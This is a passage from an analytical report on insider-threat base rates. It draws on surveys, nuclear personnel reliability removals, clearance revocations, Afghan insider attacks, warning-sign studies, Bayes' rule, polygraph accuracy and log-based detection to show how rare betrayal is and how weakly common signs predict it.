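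Figures from security vendors are higher. SpyCloud's *Insider Threat Pulse Report 2025* (2025) reports that over half of enterprises had an insider incident in the past year. SpyCloud sells protection against stolen credentials, and its figure includes incidents involving careless employees and employees whose accounts outsiders have taken over. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) repeats a figure of 83 percent from Cybersecurity Insiders, a publisher that produces surveys with security companies. An industry survey in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* gives 77 percent over 18 months.

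These figures may accurately describe the people who answered, but they should not be used to estimate how often insiders deliberately betray their companies. Companies with a recent incident have more reason to answer a survey about incidents, and the sponsors sell to worried companies. A broad definition of an incident raises the total further.

### From companies to people

A survey gives the share of companies with at least one incident, but a base rate needs incidents per person. Suppose half of all companies had an insider incident this year and each company has 5,000 employees. Converting that share to a base rate takes three steps.

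1. If incidents happen independently and at the same average rate everywhere, the share of companies with none is e^(−m), where m is the average number of incidents per company. This is the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, unrelated events.
2. Half of the companies had no incident, so e^(−m) = 0.5 and m = 0.69. The average is above one-half because some companies had two or more.
3. Dividing by the number of employees gives 0.69 / 5,000, or about 1.4 incidents per 10,000 employees a year.

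"Half of companies" and "1.4 per 10,000" describe the same situation, though the first sounds more alarming. The table repeats the calculation for other survey results and company sizes.

| Share of companies with an incident | 500 employees each | 5,000 employees each | 50,000 employees each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (lowest result in the American series) | 8.3 per 10,000 | 0.83 per 10,000 | 0.083 per 10,000 |
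| 50% | 14 per 10,000 | 1.4 per 10,000 | 0.14 per 10,000 |
| 83% (Cybersecurity Insiders) | 35 per 10,000 | 3.5 per 10,000 | 0.35 per 10,000 |

The rate per employee varies by a factor of about four across the range of survey results, but by a factor of 100 across the range of assumed company sizes. A survey that does not report how many people its respondents employ therefore gives almost no information about individuals. In the British survey, for example, if one business in 100 has an incident and the average business has 15 employees, the rate is about 7 per 10,000 employees. This is higher than the American figure, although far fewer British businesses are affected.

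The assumption that incidents are independent is also doubtful. In the survey that SecureWorld cites, 21 percent of the companies with losses had more than 20 incidents in the 18 months. If incidents were spread at random, almost no company would have had that many. Even if every other affected company had only one incident, the average would be at least 2.7 per company per year. For companies with 5,000 employees, that is 5.3 incidents per 10,000 employees per year, while the simple method gives 2.0 for the same survey. The simple method therefore understates the number of incidents when a few companies have many of them.

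A company with more than 20 insider incidents has probably counted many careless ones. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 60 percent of organizations had at least 20 insider incidents a year. Ponemon recruited only organizations that had already had a serious incident, and it classed about 23 percent of the incidents as deliberate. If the same share applied to the rate of 1.4 per 10,000 above, there would be about 32 deliberate incidents per million employees a year. That is about 90 times the known rate of espionage by Americans with security clearances, but the acts are very different and most of the company incidents are much less serious.

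The CERT collection gives a much lower figure. Its 3,000 or so cases since 1996 come to about 120 a year, or a little under one per million workers in an American workforce of roughly 140 million. CERT never tried to collect every case, and some of those it did collect were unintentional. Even so, the gap between one and 32 per million gives an idea of how many incidents never reach a court record. Keeney and colleagues list the usual reasons companies do not go to the police: the damage is too small to justify a prosecution, the evidence is too thin, or the company fears bad publicity.

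## Screened workforces of known size

Calculating rates from company surveys requires guessing how many people the companies employ. Some governments count both the people they admit to sensitive work and the people they later remove, so their removal rates are simple to calculate. Interpreting those rates is harder, because most of these people were removed over drugs, debts or arrests and had not betrayed anyone.

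### Removals from nuclear weapons duty

The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program certifies people who handle nuclear weapons. The program also covers nuclear command and control systems and special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain forms of uranium (ClearanceJobs, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained*, 2025). According to *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991), candidates go through a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel file and an interview. A certifying official then monitors them and can withdraw certification.

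Abrams collected the department's annual figures for 1975 to 1990. Enrollment fell from 119,625 to 66,510 over those years, and officials removed between 2.6 and 5.0 percent of the people enrolled each year. Altogether they removed 66,133 people in about 1.65 million person-years, or 402 per 10,000. (Abrams prints a total of 66,503, but his yearly figures and his breakdown by reason both add up to 66,133.)

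| Reason for removal | People removed | Share | Rate per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% | 121 |
| Aberrant mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% | 81 |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% | 65 |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15% | 62 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% | 42 |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% | 31 |

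Espionage, theft and sabotage have no category of their own. At the known rate of spying for the 1980s, about 1.25 per million person-years, two spies would have turned up in this workforce in 16 years. At least one did, Christopher Cooke, an Air Force lieutenant on a Titan missile crew who contacted the Soviet Embassy in 1980 and passed on information about the missiles.

The removal rate was between 4 and 5 percent a year up to 1983, then fell to about 3 percent by the end of the decade. Abrams found no evidence that monitoring had become lax. He attributes the drop mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, since drug removals fell while alcohol removals rose. More monitoring usually raises the rate of detected cases, but here it seems to have lowered the rate by deterring drug use.

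Some users may only have switched drugs. Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, points out that the military had no affordable mass urine test for LSD, and he suspects that the campaign against drugs may have increased LSD use. A user who switched to LSD would no longer have been counted in the removal figures but, in his view, would have been more dangerous.

The program also missed many users of other drugs. In the most recent survey that Abrams cites, 9 percent of all military personnel said they had used drugs in the past 12 months. In 1988 the program removed 2.8 percent of its members for all reasons combined. If its members used drugs as often as other personnel, the program caught fewer than a third of its users, even if every removal was for drugs. Screening and the fear of losing a post probably reduced members' drug use, so the program could have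 caught a larger share.

Abrams concludes from the 1,900 removals in 1990 that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, which treats the number removed over a year as the number present at once. If people served for an average of six months between becoming unreliable and losing certification, the 1,900 removals would imply 950 such people at any moment. An average of two years would imply 3,800. People who were never removed would add to either figure.

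Two technicians who had passed screening at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held certification, committed murder. In July 1989 Tommy Metcalf, who served on the submarine *Alaska*, murdered an elderly couple. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, who served on the *Michigan*, shot and killed two crewmates and a pawn shop clerk, then killed himself. The Navy later learned that people had known about Drizpaul's heavy drinking and unregistered handgun but had not told his superiors. The two cases give a rate of roughly 20 murderers per 10,000 certified people in a little over a year, but Abrams chose Bangor because of the killings, so the rate is weak evidence about other bases.

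The program is much smaller today, and covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A separate Air Force program covered another 36,464 security personnel. The grounds for removal now include unexplained wealth, which Aldrich Ames had for years without consequence.

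### Denied and revoked clearances

People whose clearances are revoked count toward a yearly base rate because they were insiders at the time. Applicants who are denied a clearance never get access, so they are not part of the population.

The Department of Homeland Security revoked the clearances of 113 of its roughly 125,000 eligible employees in fiscal 2013, or 9.0 per 10,000, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014). Many employees resign before the final decision, and in that department a resignation ends the process. The number who left this way is unknown because nobody had recorded how many people received notice that they might lose their clearance.

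The Defense Department's numbers are larger and less reliable. According to Stars and Stripes' *DOD database found unreliable for tracking security clearance revocations*, the department revoked the eligibility of more than 16,000 military and civilian employees and 2,500 contractors in five years, or about 3,700 people a year. Aftergood (2016), in *DoD Security Clearances Down by 900K Since 2013*, reports that the department's cleared population fell by 900,000 between 2013 and 2016, to 3.7 million, which implies about 4.6 million in 2013. Dividing by that earlier figure gives a rate of about 8 per 10,000 a year.

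Both the numerator and the denominator of that rate are doubtful. The contractor revocations include people working for 27 other federal agencies that follow the Defense Department's rules. In five parts of the department, GAO found more people listed as eligible for clearances than there were employees, probably because officials had not removed the names of people who had left. Dividing by 3.7 million would raise the rate to 10 per 10,000, a small change compared with the differences between workforces.

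The Army revoked about 9,300 clearances of military personnel in those years, and the Navy revoked 1,807. The Army was larger than the Navy but less than five times its size, so some of the difference probably reflects how readily each service revokes a clearance.

ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2016 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2017) lists ten unnamed intelligence agencies that denied between 0 and 6.6 percent of initial applications and revoked between 0 and 2.3 percent of the clearances they reviewed. ODNI attributes the spread partly to some agencies rejecting unsuitable applicants during hiring, before considering them for a clearance, so those rejections do not count as denials.

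These are shares of reviews, not yearly rates. If an agency reviewed everyone once every five years and revoked 2.3 percent of the clearances it reviewed, its yearly rate would be 0.46 percent, or 46 per 10,000. The percentages are blacked out in the public copy of the 2019 edition. In a later audit of seven agencies, GAO found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it checked was unreliable.

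Very few of the reasons for revoking a clearance concern betrayal. Officials apply 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance, foreign influence and the handling of protected information, but also debts, drinking, drug use, sexual behavior and psychological conditions. Someone who loses a clearance over missed mortgage payments counts the same in the total as someone who loses it for hiding a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer.

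### Alerts from continuous vetting

In the early 2020s the US government largely replaced its periodic reviews of cleared staff with continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records and alert a security officer when something changes. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of the checks, had about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025 (DCSA, 2025).

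The FBI's Rap Back service notifies an agency when an enrolled employee's fingerprints turn up in a new criminal record. ClearanceJobs Blog (2024) reports 602,000 people enrolled and 2,232 alerts during part of 2024, of which 1,258 were for arrests. That is 21 arrest alerts per 10,000 people in less than a year, so the annual rate must be higher. The rate is rough because one person can set off several alerts, and an arrest may lead to no charge.

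According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the backlog of alerts that need further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Officials must have opened at least 18,000 new cases in those three months, or more than 40 for every 10,000 of the four million people enrolled. A change in how the agency processes alerts is a more likely cause than a drop in those people's trustworthiness in one quarter. The delay also harms innocent people. ExecutiveGov reports a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions.

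Before continuous vetting began, a Defense Department pilot found information serious enough to suspend or revoke a clearance in 3 percent of its cases. This is compatible with the much lower rate of 8 per 10,000 a year, because the pilot found problems that had built up over several years, while the yearly rate counts only those that officials acted on in that year.

### Attacks by Afghan soldiers and police

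From about 2008, Afghan soldiers and police officers sometimes attacked the coalition troops who trained them and fought alongside them. These attacks are unusually well suited to estimating a base rate, because an attack exposes the attacker and the size of the Afghan forces was public. The table uses the *Long War Journal*'s tally of attacks and the approximate midyear sizes of the army and police.

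| Year | Attacks | Afghan army and police | Attacks per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 235,000 | 0.2 |
| 2011 | 16 | 290,000 | 0.6 |
| 2012 | 44 | 340,000 | 1.3 |
| 2013 | 13 | 340,000 | 0.4 |

The 2012 attacks killed 61 coalition personnel, about 15 percent of the coalition's deaths that year. About a dozen of the attacks took place in August. At that pace, the annual rate would have been about 4 per 10,000, so the yearly average understates the danger in the worst month.

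The count is not quite complete. The Associated Press reported in April 2012 that the coalition announced attacks that killed its soldiers but not those that only wounded them or missed. If there had been as many unannounced attacks as counted ones, the 2012 rate would have been 2.6 per 10,000. The denominator also includes many Afghans who never worked near foreign troops. If only a third of the Afghans in the denominator worked near them, the rate among that third was about 4 per 10,000, without the unannounced attacks.

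Afghan recruits had passed an eight-step vetting process that included letters from village elders and biometric checks. But the forces had grown by about 100,000 in two years, under pressure to replace the departing coalition, and the Taliban were trying to place and recruit people inside them. In August 2012 the coalition's commander, General John Allen, attributed about a quarter of the attacks to Taliban infiltration or pressure. Officials blamed many of the rest on personal quarrels and grievances. Many attackers died or escaped, so their motives are uncertain.

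In 2012 the coalition posted armed guards to protect its troops during joint work, and for a time restricted joint operations by small units. The Afghan government rescreened its forces and dismissed or arrested hundreds of soldiers for suspected links to insurgents. Insider attacks fell by 70 percent the next year. Coalition troops were also withdrawing and spending less time among Afghan units, so the risk per encounter probably fell by less than 70 percent.

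### Theft and sabotage at nuclear and biological sites

Nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous germs also screen their staff, but the worst incidents there have been too rare to calculate a yearly rate. In two of the best-known cases, it is not certain who was responsible.

On 5 August 2014 someone drained about 65,000 liters of lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp in Belgium. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. The turbine was outside the nuclear part of the plant and no radiation escaped, but repairs kept the reactor offline until December, and the incident cost more than 100 million euros. Investigators suspected sabotage by someone with access and have never publicly identified a culprit. The inquiry also drew attention to Ilyass Boughalab, a former contractor at Doel who had passed a security check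 and later left to fight in Syria. He had stopped working there in 2012 and could not have drained the oil.

A count of convicted or dismissed saboteurs would omit the Doel case, even though the damage proves that it happened. The person responsible may still work there or at another plant.

Letters containing anthrax spores, mailed in September and October 2001, killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent them alone. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so he never stood trial, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. The department's evidence included his control of a flask of anthrax spores known as RMR-1029 and the unusual hours he spent alone in his laboratory on nights before the mailings.

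A National Academies committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and concluded in 2011 that it could not by itself establish where the spores had come from. The genetic evidence was consistent with spores grown from the flask, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee did not assess the rest of the case against Ivins, so its doubts weaken one part of the FBI's argument but do not clear him. A separate panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which accepted the FBI's conclusion, found that his psychiatric history should have kept him from getting a clearance.

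Since 2003, Americans who work with the most dangerous germs and toxins have needed individual approval after an FBI check. If about 10,000 people have held that approval at any one time, that makes about 230,000 person-years without a known attack like the 2001 anthrax letters. By the rule of three (three divided by the person-years), the true rate could still be as high as 0.13 per 10,000 person-years, several times the estimated rate of espionage.

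Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two scholars of nuclear security, write in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose circumstances are known. In one such theft in 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian plant near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts that the plant's accounting treated as normal losses. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him along with some neighbors who had stolen batteries.

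Bunn and Sagan mainly warn managers against believing that serious betrayal cannot happen in their own organization. Most managers will never see a case, so their experience seems to confirm the belief. They also advise against relying on background checks, or on any other single safeguard, and against assuming that insiders always act alone. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her together in 1984, and a rule requiring two people to be present would not have stopped them.

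Like Carnegie Mellon's collection of company cases, the guide covers only failures, so it can show that a safeguard has failed but not how often it fails. That may be enough for a security office protecting bomb material, since a single theft could be catastrophic even if thefts are extremely rare.

### The rates side by side

The table shows the rates on one scale, alongside the estimates for companies and for spies among Americans with clearances. It omits the anthrax letters and Doel 4 because there is no reliable count of the people with comparable access.

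| Event | Count | Person-years | Rate per 10,000 | Cases it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from nuclear weapons duty, 1975–1990 | 66,133 | 1.65 million | 402 | Unreliable people who hid their problems |
| Clearance revoked at the intelligence agency with the highest share, 2016 | 2.3% of reviews | One review per person every five years (assumed) | 46 | People who resigned first |
| Arrest alert from Rap Back, part of 2024 | 1,258 | Under 602,000 | Over 21 | Offenses that led to no arrest |
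| Clearance revoked, Homeland Security, 2013 | 113 | 125,000 | 9.0 | People who resigned first |
| Clearance revoked, Defense Department, 2009–2013 | About 18,500 | About 23 million | 8 | People who resigned first |
| Attack by Afghan soldiers or police, 2012 | 44 | 340,000 | 1.3 | Attacks that the coalition did not announce |
| Deliberate incident in a company, from surveys | Estimated | Estimated | 0.3 | Incidents that nobody noticed |
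| Espionage by cleared Americans, adjusted for undetected spies | About 220 | 104 million | 0.02 | Errors in the adjustment |
| Espionage by cleared Americans, publicly known, 1990–2015 | 37 | 104 million | 0.004 | Spies never publicly identified |

Removal from nuclear duty is about 110,000 times as common as publicly known espionage, and about 19,000 times the adjusted estimate. The two rows count different events, so neither ratio shows that nuclear crews are less loyal than other people with clearances. Most removals were for drug use, drinking, attitude or psychological problems, which make a person unsafe near a weapon even if they don't intend to betray anyone.

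The standard of proof also differs. A certifying official needs only a reasonable doubt about someone's reliability to remove them, and changes to the program in the late 1980s let officials remove people for aberrant behavior without a doctor's confirmation. A spy enters the public record only after investigators have found clear evidence of an act. Lowering the standard for removal or raising the standard for identifying spies would widen the gap between removals and known spies even if no one's behavior changed.

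Removals may also prevent some betrayals. A technician who loses access because of debts cannot later sell what he would have learned. Nobody can count the betrayals that removals prevented, so the espionage rate for a screened workforce reflects both the people and the screening. An organization without the same screening might have a higher rate.

The gap is smaller when officials remove people for a specific danger. If the Afghan government's hundreds of dismissals and arrests in 2012 came to 300, the removal rate was about 9 per 10,000, roughly seven times the rate of attacks. Even so, most of the people removed had attacked no one, and some attackers had passed every check.

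## Warning signs and how well they pick out insiders

Security programs watch for debt, drinking and erratic behavior partly because many caught insiders had these problems, but many loyal employees have them too. A sign helps find insiders only if it is more common among them than among their colleagues, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more common it is. If 30 percent of spies and 10 percent of other employees are in debt, debt has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 30 percent of both groups are in debt, the ratio is 1 and debt does not help identify spies.

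Most studies of warning signs look only at caught insiders, so they supply the first percentage and leave out the second.

### Signs among caught spies

Herbig recorded the personal troubles that published accounts mention for the 209 people in PERSEREC's database. The table lists the main ones, and one person can appear in several rows.

| Sign | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
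| Unexplained affluence while spying | 44 | 21% |
| Greed or a strong wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Radically changed behavior, before spying only | 7 | 3% |
| Radically changed behavior, before and during spying | 9 | 4% |
| Radically changed behavior, during spying only | 13 | 6% |

Money problems are the most common warning sign. Only 29 people, or 14 percent, changed their behavior radically, and 13 of those did so after they had begun to spy.

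Herbig also looked for triggers, events that pushed someone already under strain into acting, such as one more lawyer's bill during a difficult divorce. She found an immediate financial crisis in 16 cases, a conflict at work or with another person in 16, a separation in 5 and a threat in 2, so at most 39 people, or 19 percent, had a known trigger.

Much of this information is missing, and the percentages count each gap in the record as if the sign were absent. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* uses a database of 148 American spies that ends in 1998 and overlaps with PERSEREC's. It lists 58 people with foreign relatives and 39 without, and the records did not settle the question for the other 51. Foreign relatives appear in 39 percent of all the cases, but in 60 percent of the cases where the records gave an answer. Fischer writes that 39 percent is substantially higher than the share among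 cleared staff, but she gives no figure for that share.

Unexplained affluence is a result of spying, so it cannot warn anyone beforehand. Sudden wealth is a good reason to look at someone like Aldrich Ames, but most spies are paid little or nothing. Of the 115 spies whose payments Fischer could estimate, 51 received nothing, 30 received $10,000 or less, and 34 (30 percent) received more. Herbig's 21 percent may therefore include most of the spies who had enough money to attract attention.

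Fischer found drug or alcohol abuse in over 42 percent of the cases. It was more common among people caught before they had passed any secrets. Heavy drinkers may be more careless and so easier to catch, in which case the figure overstates how common heavy drinking is among all spies, including those never caught.

### Signs among saboteurs

Keeney and colleagues had better sources for their 49 sabotage cases, including investigators' files and interviews:

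- Eighty-five percent of the saboteurs held a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work. Others regarded 57 percent as disgruntled.
- A particular event or series of events set off 92 percent of the attacks. The most common was dismissal (47 percent), followed by a dispute with the employer (20 percent) and a demotion or transfer (13 percent).
- Eighty percent had already worried someone by their behavior, such as lateness, absences, arguments with coworkers or poor work. Someone at work had nearly always noticed.
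- Sixty-two percent planned the attack in advance, and in 37 percent of cases the planning was noticeable.
- In 31 percent of cases, other people knew something about the plans, intentions or activities.
- Twenty percent threatened harm, but only one of them threatened the target directly. The others told people whom the attack did not affect.

Coworkers knew about the attack more often than any other group. They had information in 64 percent of the cases where anyone did, or about one in five of all cases. In the other four-fifths, coworkers could have reported the saboteur's mood or conduct but had no inside knowledge of the attack.

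These percentages are much higher than those for spies, partly because the studies calculated them differently. Keeney and colleagues left out cases with no information on a question, while Herbig's percentages include them. Saboteurs also have less reason to hide their feelings about an employer than spies who hope to stay for years.

Herbig summarizes a 2006 comparison of spies and saboteurs by Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. Most people in both groups had predispositions such as poor reactions to stress and a tendency to break rules. Stressful events, including punishment at work, made the offense more likely in most cases. Colleagues could often see troubling behavior beforehand, and computer activity could have alerted the employer. Employers often ignored or missed rule violations, and weak access controls made both crimes easier.

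The comparison shows that spies and saboteurs have much in common, which is a reason to study them together. But it included only guilty people, and many organizations that have never had a spy also overlook broken rules and employ people who react badly to stress.

### The critical path

The most widely used account of how these signs fit together comes from a psychologist, Eric Shaw, and his coauthor Laura Sellers. In 2015, Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, described four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

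1. Personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, alcoholism, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group.
2. Stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial. Good events that demand a lot of adjustment also count.
3. Concerning behaviors at work, such as security violations, unreported foreign travel or quarrels with colleagues.
4. Problematic responses by the organization, such as ignoring the behavior, investigating it badly, or dismissing the person abruptly.

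Chelsea Manning's case fits all four. Manning had long-standing connections to hackers and had gone through family upheaval and lost jobs. The Army reprimanded her for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility, and she reacted violently to counseling about her performance. Supervisors took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified systems.

Shaw and Sellers write that only a small minority of people with these predispositions go on to harm their employers, and that good management can take someone off the path. They call the ability to predict insider acts "not well established."

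The last element is hard to test. In all three of their historical examples, including Benedict Arnold and the Washington Navy Yard gunman Aaron Alexis, they count the organization's failure to act as the problematic response. An organization that suffers an attack has by definition failed to prevent it, so an analyst can nearly always find a response to criticize. The same behavior can also count under more than one heading, because a predisposition that shows during employment becomes a concerning behavior.

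Findings that appear to come from three studies probably rest on the same 49 cases. Shaw and Sellers credit a 2010 analysis with the finding that 80 percent of offenders had already caused concern, and a study of financial firms with the finding that planning was noticeable in 37 percent of cases and that others knew in 31 percent. All three figures match the 2005 sabotage study, which covered 49 cases, as does the breakdown of who knew. Shaw and Sellers also say that dismissed employees commit more than 80 percent of sabotage, but in the 2005 study former employees committed 59 percent, and about half of them had been fired.

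The unpublished 2010 analysis found that 78 percent of insiders had at least one negative experience at work before first contacting a foreign government, and 92 percent had one before handing over controlled information. The second figure could not be lower, because the second period includes the first. Most people who work for years get a bad review or have a quarrel, so these figures alone don't show how well such experiences pick out insiders.

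In *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security*, Shaw describes later additions to the model, based partly on feedback from more than 2,000 trained practitioners. The additions include mergers, leadership changes, immaturity and events that affect a whole community, such as the Covid-19 pandemic. A pandemic may raise the number of insiders, but it cannot help an office identify them, because everyone on the staff went through it.

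### Comparing insiders with everyone else

A proper test would compare caught insiders with innocent employees who had the same jobs, ages and length of service. Researchers would search the same records for both groups without knowing which employees had been caught. No published study of espionage appears to have done this.

Surveys of the general population give a rough check, and several familiar signs do poorly:

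- Thirty percent of the saboteurs had an arrest record. Brame and colleagues (2012), in a national study of young Americans, estimated that police had arrested about 30 percent of them by age 23, leaving out minor traffic offenses. The saboteurs were nearly all men, with an average age of 32, so their rate looks ordinary.
- The Urban Institute (2014), in *Delinquent Debt in America*, found that 35 percent of adults with a credit record had a debt in collections. That is close to the 33 percent of spies who had trouble with debt.
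- Grant and colleagues (2015), in a large national survey, found that 36 percent of American men had met the criteria for an alcohol use disorder at some point in their lives. Fischer's 42 percent of spies includes drug abuse as well.

The spies' figures are minimums because records are incomplete, and cleared employees probably have fewer debts and arrests than the public because investigators check for both. The true likelihood ratios are therefore probably above 1, but these comparisons give no evidence that they are large.

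Shaw reports that software can find signs of disgruntlement in employees' messages by measuring anger, blame and feelings of victimization. The results separated merely unhappy employees from those with other indicators of insider risk. The study had a comparison group, but it used one set of warning signs to predict another, so it doesn't show whether either set predicts betrayal.

The critical path's developers have also reported a pilot test in which the average risk score was 14.8 for employees known to be sound, 27.0 for people referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. The model predicts this order, but investigators have usually searched an offender's whole life, which gives scorers more to count. The averages also do not show how many innocent people score as high as the offenders, which a security office needs to know.

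### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone is a spy after a sign appears. In its simplest form it uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one cleared employee in a million is a spy and that debt is three times as common among spies as among others. The calculation can be checked by counting people:

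1. In a workforce of 3 million there are 3 spies.
2. If a third of spies are in debt, one of the 3 spies is in debt. If 11 percent of loyal employees are in debt, so are 330,000 of them.
3. One indebted employee in about 330,000 is therefore a spy, or 3 in a million.

Debt triples the probability that an employee is a spy, from 1 in a million to about 3 in a million. An officer who investigated every indebted employee would clear about 330,000 people for each spy found, and would miss the two spies who were not in debt. Being free of debt lowers the probability only to about 0.75 in a million.

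The second column of the table uses the one-in-a-million starting point. The third uses the estimate of 1 spy in 47,000 cleared people at any moment, which allows for undetected spies.

| Likelihood ratio of the sign | Chance of being a spy, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 | Starting from 1 in 47,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 470 |
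| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 6 |

Common traits cannot have likelihood ratios as high as those in the lower rows. If 10 percent of loyal employees have a trait, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, even if every spy has it. Personality disorders affect about one American in ten, so their ratio has about the same limit. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, examined whether screening every Defense Department applicant could prevent attacks. According to the Office of People Analytics, the Pentagon office that published the study, the research and the experts they interviewed suggested that such traits are relevant to the risk. However, a person with a relevant trait can still be very unlikely to be an insider threat.

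Several signs together pick out insiders better than one. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so four signs with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 81. It would take 13 such signs to raise a one-in-a-million chance above even odds. Real signs are not independent. For example, a failing marriage can lead to drinking, debt and arguments at work, so an analyst who multiplies all four ratios counts the same trouble several times.

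The ratios are probably too high, because warning signs help investigators catch people. Suppose investigators catch one spy in six, and debt is half as common among the spies they miss. If 33 percent of caught spies are in debt, only about 19 percent of all spies would be. With 11 percent of loyal employees in debt, the true ratio would be about 1.75 instead of 3.

### Polygraph tests

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists. It uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. Lowering the threshold for failing the test catches more spies but also accuses more innocent people.

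| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

The test has a likelihood ratio of 5 at the first threshold and about 51 at the second. Failing at the second threshold is therefore about ten times stronger evidence that someone is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The better choice depends on what happens to people who fail.

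The example favors the polygraph by assuming that 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy, which is 47 times the estimate used above. At a rate of 1 in 47,000, someone who failed would have about a 1 in 9,400 chance of being a spy under the first threshold and about a 1 in 920 chance under the second.

The example also assumes an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The National Research Council plotted 52 sets of laboratory data, many with an index between 0.81 and 0.91. Unlike some spies, the people tested had no training in how to beat a polygraph. Most of the experiments involved a mock crime, and the Council notes that the consequences of failing almost never matched those in real life. It found no good evidence for polygraph examiners' argument that real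 fear makes the test more accurate.

Screening is also harder than investigating a known crime. An examiner who asks about a specific theft knows what would count as a truthful answer, but a screening question, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, leaves the employee to decide what counts. Research on screening was "too limited to support any judgments", so the committee had to use studies of specific incidents. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

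The test can still draw out admissions, as it did with Edward Lee Howard, and it may discourage some people from spying. These benefits depend on what employees believe about the machine, so they would remain even if its readings were worthless.

### Searching computer records for unusual behavior

Computer monitoring produces far more data than interviews, and researchers can test detection methods by planting simulated cases in the data. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator and colleagues, 2013) describes such a test at a company where monitoring software recorded about 5.5 million actions a day by roughly 5,500 employees. A separate team wrote scenarios of malicious insiders and inserted the matching activity into the records. The researchers tried several methods of finding it, using more than 100 measures of behavior, and ranked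 each employee's activity day by day.

The best results reached 0.979 on the accuracy index. Over two months of data, the 50 highest-ranked days included up to 65 times as many planted days as a random 50 would have. The innocent comparison group was a real workforce doing its normal work.

The score still depends on the base rate. If one employee-day in a million were malicious and the method kept the same 65-fold advantage, about one top-50 list in 300 would contain a malicious day. After finding nothing in hundreds of lists, analysts might well stop reading them carefully.

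The earlier result also came from the best of many methods, and an office could not know in advance which one that would be. To address this, Young and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, combined methods without being told what the planted cases were. Over eight months of real data, the combination came within 5 percent of the best single method identified afterward, so the earlier result looks less like luck.

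Nobody can be sure that real insiders behave like the scenarios used to test detection. Most later trials have used synthetic records such as the CERT dataset. The fraudsters in the Carnegie Mellon collection used ordinary commands during working hours, and Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for months before anyone looked at them.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has published real records of 58 days of activity on its own network. They contain more than a billion login events, including 749 by testers posing as intruders. The testers used compromised accounts, so their logins looked like those of insiders. A detector that caught all 749 and wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 of the rest would raise about 105,000 false alarms, or 140 for each real one.

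### Why colleagues rarely report

Cleared employees must report behavior that may matter to security, but few do. Herbig describes several PERSEREC studies of why. In a 1994 national poll, respondents split evenly between reporting a rule-breaker at once and first telling the person to stop. Focus group participants in 2003 said they were generally reluctant to turn people in, but would do so if the conduct was serious and clearly related to security.

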